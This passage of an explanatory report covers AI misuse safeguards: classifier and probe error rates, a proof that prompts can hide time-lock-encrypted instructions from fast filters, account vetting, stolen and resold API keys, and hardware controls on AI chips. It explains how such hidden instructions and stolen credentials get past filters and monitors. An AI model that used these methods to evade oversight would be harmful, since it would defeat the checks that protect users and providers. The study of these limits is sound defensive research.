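The two checks together miss about 15 forbidden requests, compared with 5 for the filter alone, but they block about 4,950 fewer permitted requests. Using both is worthwhile unless missing a forbidden request does more than about 520 times as much harm as blocking a permitted one. It is clearly worthwhile for requests for jokes that break a content rule, but may not be for requests for help with a biological weapon.

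The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the same unusual wording confused both, the second check might confirm 20% of the wrongly flagged requests instead of 1%. Both checks would then flag about 1,000 permitted requests, and only 8% of the requests flagged by both would be forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of a classifier and a probe, which suggests that the probe's mistakes overlap less with a classifier's. Combining a classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

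Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 100 of the million requests were forbidden, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how the provider responds. A student whose chemistry question is refused can usually ask another way, but a company that loses its account may lose the service its own customers depend on. A provider can therefore withhold a single answer on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to ban a user.

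### A cryptographic limit on filters

Better training could improve all these figures, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter can work, however well trained, if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. Filters are usually faster because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and its developers would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

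The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. The maker of such a puzzle can work out the answer quickly, but anyone else needs a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, so extra computers do not help. The best-known puzzle asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times.

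A small example shows the maker's shortcut. Let r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10. An ordinary solver starts with 2, squares it ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and can therefore replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, so solvers cannot easily find them, and the maker can choose t to make the squaring take as long as they want.

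Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who encrypts a harmful instruction, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted text looks like random digits. The attacker feeds these digits to a program that writes ordinary prompts, in place of the random digits it normally uses to choose words. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The researchers construct a model that recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

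Related results have been proved for other filters, each under its own assumption. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A filter runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter faces | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, no shared secret | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
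| A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time prompt filters | One-way functions exist |
| A model with a public key that the attacker uses | All polynomial-time prompt filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers whose harm is hard to recognise | Efficient output filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The result on filtering answers matters most when an answer's consequences are hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers. They also show that a filter allowed to rewrite prompts can fail if hidden marks in the text can survive the rewriting.

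These theorems show that such models can exist, but not that today's models behave this way. The researchers concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, but say that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. A provider that trained its own model has some reason to doubt that the model contains a hidden puzzle-solver, but less reason if someone could have tampered with the training.

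The proofs also do not cover filters that can examine the model's internals. Anthropic's probe is such a filter, so the theorems neither rule it out nor show that it works. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe system cannot separate intelligence from judgement, which would mean building the judgement into the model. Their theorems support the claim that the two cannot be separated, but do not settle whether developers can build reliable judgement into a model. The refusals of today's models are not encouraging evidence that they can.

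The limit on judging a user's purpose is more basic. If two users with different purposes leave identical records, no amount of computing power can tell them apart, so this limit does not depend on cryptography.

### Whether the cryptography of 2026 changes the proof

The theorems depend on unproven assumptions, and AI models found several weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding undermines the theorems, because they don't depend on those particular schemes being secure. The result on shared keys, for example, requires only that some one-way function exists, so it could still hold if one candidate function were broken.

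Anthropic's results on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer cryptography, come closer. Some recent time-lock puzzles rely on a version of a lattice problem called Learning With Errors. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a quantum attack that is in principle much faster on certain structured versions of this problem. It found no better attack for ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, so puzzles based on unstructured lattices seem unaffected. The puzzle with two secret primes was already vulnerable to a large quantum computer, which could find the primes.

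On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet say whether the weaknesses affect the puzzle with two primes. The Financial Times, as relayed by Bloomingbit, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that also depends on keeping two primes secret. This is reassuring for the puzzle, but someone might still find a faster way to do the repeated squaring without finding the primes.

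If one of the assumptions turned out to be false, the proof that depends on it would fail. That would remove one reason for thinking a working filter is impossible, but it would not give providers such a filter.

### Limiting who gets the strongest abilities

In the same announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI add a new use restriction, saying they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers develop such attacks as part of their work, because people come to trust a system when it withstands them. The companies themselves cite Shafi Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

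Access restrictions are one way to deal with this conflict. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic handles requests about hacking. Its most capable models block some activities, such as developing ransomware, for everyone. A Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals continue riskier tasks that are also part of defensive work.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for such a task, 100 of them from attackers. Refusing all 10,000 blocks 99 legitimate requests for each one from an attacker. Now suppose the provider vets users and accepts these requests only from approved accounts. Approved users make 9,000 of the legitimate requests, and attackers get 10 of theirs through with stolen accounts. The provider then refuses 900 legitimate requests and 90 from attackers, a ratio of 10 to 1. Vetting restores most of the legitimate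 use but lets some misuse through.

Vetting users also suits biology. A vaccine laboratory can show that its researchers work there and what they are working on, and a provider cannot learn either from a question about a virus. The provider still has reason to review accounts after approving them, since a vetted researcher can misuse an answer.

Providers also delay releasing their models' strongest abilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic used Project Glasswing to study its most capable model's hacking ability before a wider release. It has extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according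 to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards and limited access help. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Anthropic says the safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. But attackers may have found older models good enough, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic caught.

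Regional bans use a user's location or nationality as a proxy for risk. Anthropic enforces one through its Supported Regions Policy. It cited this policy and its usage policy when it banned the 16 accounts of two Iranian units, which had built surveillance software with Claude despite the regional ban. Such a ban can shut out a student more reliably than a security agency in the same country, because the agency can usually arrange a foreign connection and a false name, while the student may lack the means or be unwilling to break the rules.

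### Stolen keys and resold access

Some attackers avoid identity checks by using someone else's account. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in that customer's name. Anthropic found criminals who collected keys from public code, mobile apps and breached companies, then used or sold them.

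A stolen key is worth money, lets the thief use computing at the customer's expense, and makes the thief's requests look like the customer's. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, mixing those requests with the owners' normal traffic. A criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the keys in these cases were stolen from its customers, not from its own systems.

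A stolen key makes account review less reliable. The owner's long, innocent history makes the thief look trustworthy, and the owner can look guilty because of the thief's requests. If the provider bans the account, it may cut off the victim while the thief moves on to another key.

Resellers buy or steal access and offer it to many people at a discount, so the provider sees the reseller's account and not the people behind it. Buyers also take risks. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details to sell to other resellers.

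Vetted programmes are attractive targets for the same reason, and a programme with 150 members is only as secure as its least secure member. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker had earlier stolen working keys for several providers from one vendor, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

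The problem continued after Anthropic's report. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described on 24 November 2026 a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not the total number of such bans or a measure of how common misuse is. They compared the accounts' activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

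Most of the 832 account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, with 560 (67.3%) using it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Several features that investigators traditionally rely on were poor indicators of danger. A user's technical skill and the number of methods they used were only weakly related to the rest of their risk score or to the score itself. The most dangerous case, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but the campaign's operators had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack without them. A monitor that counts suspicious methods would have ranked the campaign far too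 low.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this to mean that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also devised the score itself and bases it partly on its own classifiers, so a change in what they detect could change the scores.

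Anthropic has used the study's results to expand its classifiers and probes, and is developing ways to detect software that runs many steps of an attack automatically. These may catch the next campaign sooner. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may leave out attackers who behave differently, and the monitors it helped to improve may miss them too.

### The cost to other users

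Users lose some privacy through both account review and identity checks. To limit this, Clifford suggests reporting broad patterns of misuse without letting staff examine individual users' data. These reports can help a provider decide which safeguards to improve, but not whether a particular customer deserves a ban, because that usually requires somebody to read the customer's conversations.

Storing identity documents also creates a risk of theft. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. An AI provider that kept copies of its users' passports would be a similar target, and thieves might also learn what each person had asked about their health or politics.

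Checks on employment and location exclude people unevenly. A large security company can supply references and a contract, while an independent researcher may have neither. A programme that accepts only established organisations strengthens the defences of those already best protected.

These burdens are easier to justify when the provider limits the checks to a few dangerous abilities. Asking for identification before a model helps to exploit a software flaw affects relatively few people and may prevent serious harm. If the provider checked everyone, it would also burden people who only want help with a letter or a recipe, and criminals with stolen accounts would still get in. A provider can reduce the burden further by deleting identity documents once it has checked them, offering other ways to prove a legitimate need, and letting users appeal mistaken bans to a person who can reverse them.

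## Restrictions built into chips

A provider can enforce its classifiers only on computers it controls. When a customer runs the model on its own machines, as the Pentagon did with Claude, the customer decides which checks to keep. Some researchers therefore want to build rules into the hardware, where neither the user nor the provider could easily remove them. Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make the best ones, so a rule added at the factory could reach most big data centres.

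### How a chip would prove what it did

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed one such system, flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They designed it mainly to let rival states check each other's AI development without revealing secrets.

In their design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and an added chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block them. It also writes receipts, which are records of what data the AI chip processed and how. It signs each receipt with a secret key stored inside the enclosure, so outsiders can check which device produced it and that nobody has altered it.

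Suppose a treaty limits the training of any model to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁴, 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a new model. Their guarantee processors trace the receipts back to the start of training, add up the operations and issue a new receipt that shows only that the total is below 10²⁵. The other state learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact total, the data or the design of the model.

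To prove that it has not secretly trained a larger model, the developer has to account for everything its chips did. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the receipts cover only half of those operations, a forbidden training run could fit in the gap. If they cover 97%, the gap is about 8 × 10²³ operations a month, and the developer would need about 13 months to hide a run that reached the limit.

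This works only for claims that a program can calculate from the receipts. A program may not be able to calculate whether a model is "safe", in which case an inspector would have to read the detailed receipts and the developer would lose some privacy.

### From a claim to an enforced rule

If the guarantee processor can check a claim on its own, it can probably also enforce the claim by blocking any operation that would make it false. In the example, the processor would stop the training run before the total passed 10²⁵.

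The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could have the power to change the rules. To make sure that owners install new rules, the guarantee processor could shut down the AI chip unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. An authority could also issue temporary licences for activities such as very large training runs. Expiry is more reliable than an order to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the order.

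An owner might try to open the enclosure and remove the guarantee processor. Sensors would detect the attempt and trigger a wipe of the secret key that the device needs to sign receipts. The device could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past behaviour. Guaranteeing future behaviour requires a destructive response to tampering, because an owner who no longer minded getting caught could otherwise break the seal and carry on.

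### What exists so far

Some of the technology needed for such restrictions already exists. Certain AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip processes it and lets others verify how the chip is configured. Researchers have used this to build a prototype test that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

The complete flexHEG system was still a design in April 2025. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), a paper on how states could check a halt to such research, lists verification of chip use among the methods that still need significant development.

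Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the system.

| Change | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the chip or on its board | Best security and access to data | Takes years and needs the manufacturer's help |
| A separate part added to existing machines | Quicker, and less dependent on the manufacturer | Easier to detach from the chip |
| New firmware, the chip's built-in code | Works on some chips already in use | Relies on the chip's existing security and usually needs the manufacturer's signature |
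| Software on the computer that manages the chip | Easiest for outsiders to build | Easiest for the owner to replace |

The most secure option is also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the circuits to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the changeover would have ended between about 2029 and 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they took the quicker, weaker options seriously.

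### Which rules suit a chip

| Rule | What the device would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model beyond a set amount of computation | The number of operations | A fixed limit goes out of date |
| Operate only in permitted countries | How quickly the chip answers a distant computer | Location does not show who is using the chip |
| Run only approved models | The identity of the model | Someone has to decide which models are safe |
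| Do not use answers for a forbidden purpose | Nothing on the chip shows this | The use happens elsewhere |

A limit on computation is the easiest of these to state exactly, but it uses computation as a proxy for danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours such limits but accepts that better training methods will make any fixed number obsolete. If the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years to give the same protection. Developers could also train several smaller models, each within the limit, and combine them. Petrie and colleagues think the combination would be less capable than a single large model, so a lower limit could partly compensate.

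A rule about approved models could help when customers run a model privately. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on particular flexHEG devices and only with a specified classifier. The customer's requests would stay private, and the customer could not remove the classifier.

Scher is less optimistic about approved lists. It is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and hard for a chip to prove which model it is running when so much of the hardware and software is proprietary. The closest precedent is the digital locks on films and music, which Scher says have a poor record.

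Even a classifier that nobody can remove has no more information about a user's purpose than one in a provider's data centre. Petrie and colleagues note that searching for weaknesses in a computer system involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Their design could also help a state show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres, but a model in such a centre can still be used to choose targets for a drone over a network. Petrie and colleagues suggest putting flexHEG devices in the weapons themselves, but say it would be very difficult to stop an army from replacing them in a war.

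Scher argues that the difficulty of monitoring chips depends on how a rule defines the forbidden activity. If the rule bans all new training, a monitor only has to distinguish training from running a finished model, which may differ in power consumption and memory use. If the rule bans only research that would advance the most capable AI, the monitor has to distinguish that research from other research that uses the chips in much the same way. A broad ban is therefore easier to enforce, but it also stops, for example, a hospital from training a model to read scans.

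### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, tried a much simpler restriction in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its video game graphics cards. On 18 February, it announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, checked for distinctive features of the Ethereum mining calculation.

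The driver had no information about who owned the card or why they were mining, so a teenager who mined overnight to pay for the card got the same limit as a warehouse full of machines. At first, a warehouse operator could avoid the limit by switching to a different cryptocurrency.

Nvidia said the check also relied on the chip and its firmware, so miners could not bypass it just by replacing the driver. But in March 2021 the company accidentally released a developer driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies continued to circulate. In May it extended the limiter to several other cards. By August, third-party software had raised the mining speed of limited cards from about 50% to about 70% of their full speed. Another program restored roughly all of it in May 2022, and Ethereum abandoned mining four months later.

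Ethereum mining was easy to target because it used one published calculation that changed little. AI developers change their methods constantly, so a rule that depended on recognising a particular kind of AI work would probably be harder to maintain. FlexHEG would also share the risk shown by the accidental driver release, because a chip can check that an update comes from the right organisation but not that the organisation meant to release it. Some versions of flexHEG would make such an accident less likely by requiring several organisations to sign each update.

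The case is weaker evidence about whether someone could break a flexHEG device. Nvidia's cards had no sealed enclosure, and their owners kept them at home, where nobody inspected them. The limiter also had to recognise one particular calculation, which a rule about location or total computation does not require. It still slowed many miners for more than a year before it failed.

### Rules on where chips are

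The chip restriction closest to becoming law is based on location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the controls by sending the chips through other countries.

A distant computer can check a chip's location by timing its answers. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it within 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal can travel at most 750 kilometres each way in that time. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The method assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues want better physical protection for the keys.

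Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". Either a technical mechanism or periodic inspections would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

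Congress has since taken up chip tracking in its annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on the text that day, so the requirements were not law.

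The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This would cover a gap in location checks, which don't detect when a company in China rents a chip in Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip's location in Singapore doesn't show whether it is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

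The industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 the company had announced a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

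*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's CSET, expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It recommends combining timed signals with physical inspections, which would add to the expense. It concludes that such a system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more costly, but has significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

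### Cost, privacy and control of the keys

Nobody has a reliable figure for what flexHEG would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data-centre owners might tolerate a cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to comply with regulations and 20% with strong political support. False alarms could cost more than the hardware if they stopped a large training run or destroyed working chips.

Proponents say flexHEG could protect privacy, because a device can confirm that its owner obeyed a rule without revealing anything else. In the original vision, no authority would have needed to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions would need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are. This would still be less intrusive than letting inspectors read every developer's code, but a government could use the register to find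 people it wanted to stop.

Abuse of the keys is a more serious danger. A government with sole power to renew licences could shut down the chips of a foreign rival or a critical newspaper. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggest several protections. New rules could require the approval of several major states. The devices could verify claims without enforcing anything, which would give governments no new means of coercion. Or every chip could keep a basic set of permitted uses that no authority could withdraw.

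Each protection has a drawback. States that disagree about most things may still agree to restrict their critics. A device that only verifies cannot stop an owner who is willing to break the rules openly. Making the basic permissions impossible to withdraw also prevents any authority from reliably correcting a mistake in them. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that early devices could block future updates that added surveillance, so the owner would have to trust whoever approves the updates.

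Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its responses requires neither. This is a good argument for location checks, but it doesn't defend chips that stop working when their licence expires.

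A rule that requires new circuits would not affect chips already in use. Owners could add separate parts to some of these chips, and manufacturers could send others new firmware, but someone with a smuggled chip has strong reason to refuse both. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the work that needs the most computing power, and that intelligence agencies would have to look for smaller projects.

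That leaves out a lot of AI research and use. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Running a trained model also takes relatively few chips. Most of the prohibited uses that Anthropic found, such as writing guidance software or sorting citizens by their politics, involved running an already trained model. Someone with an open-weight model and a few unrestricted chips could do the same work without any device recording it.
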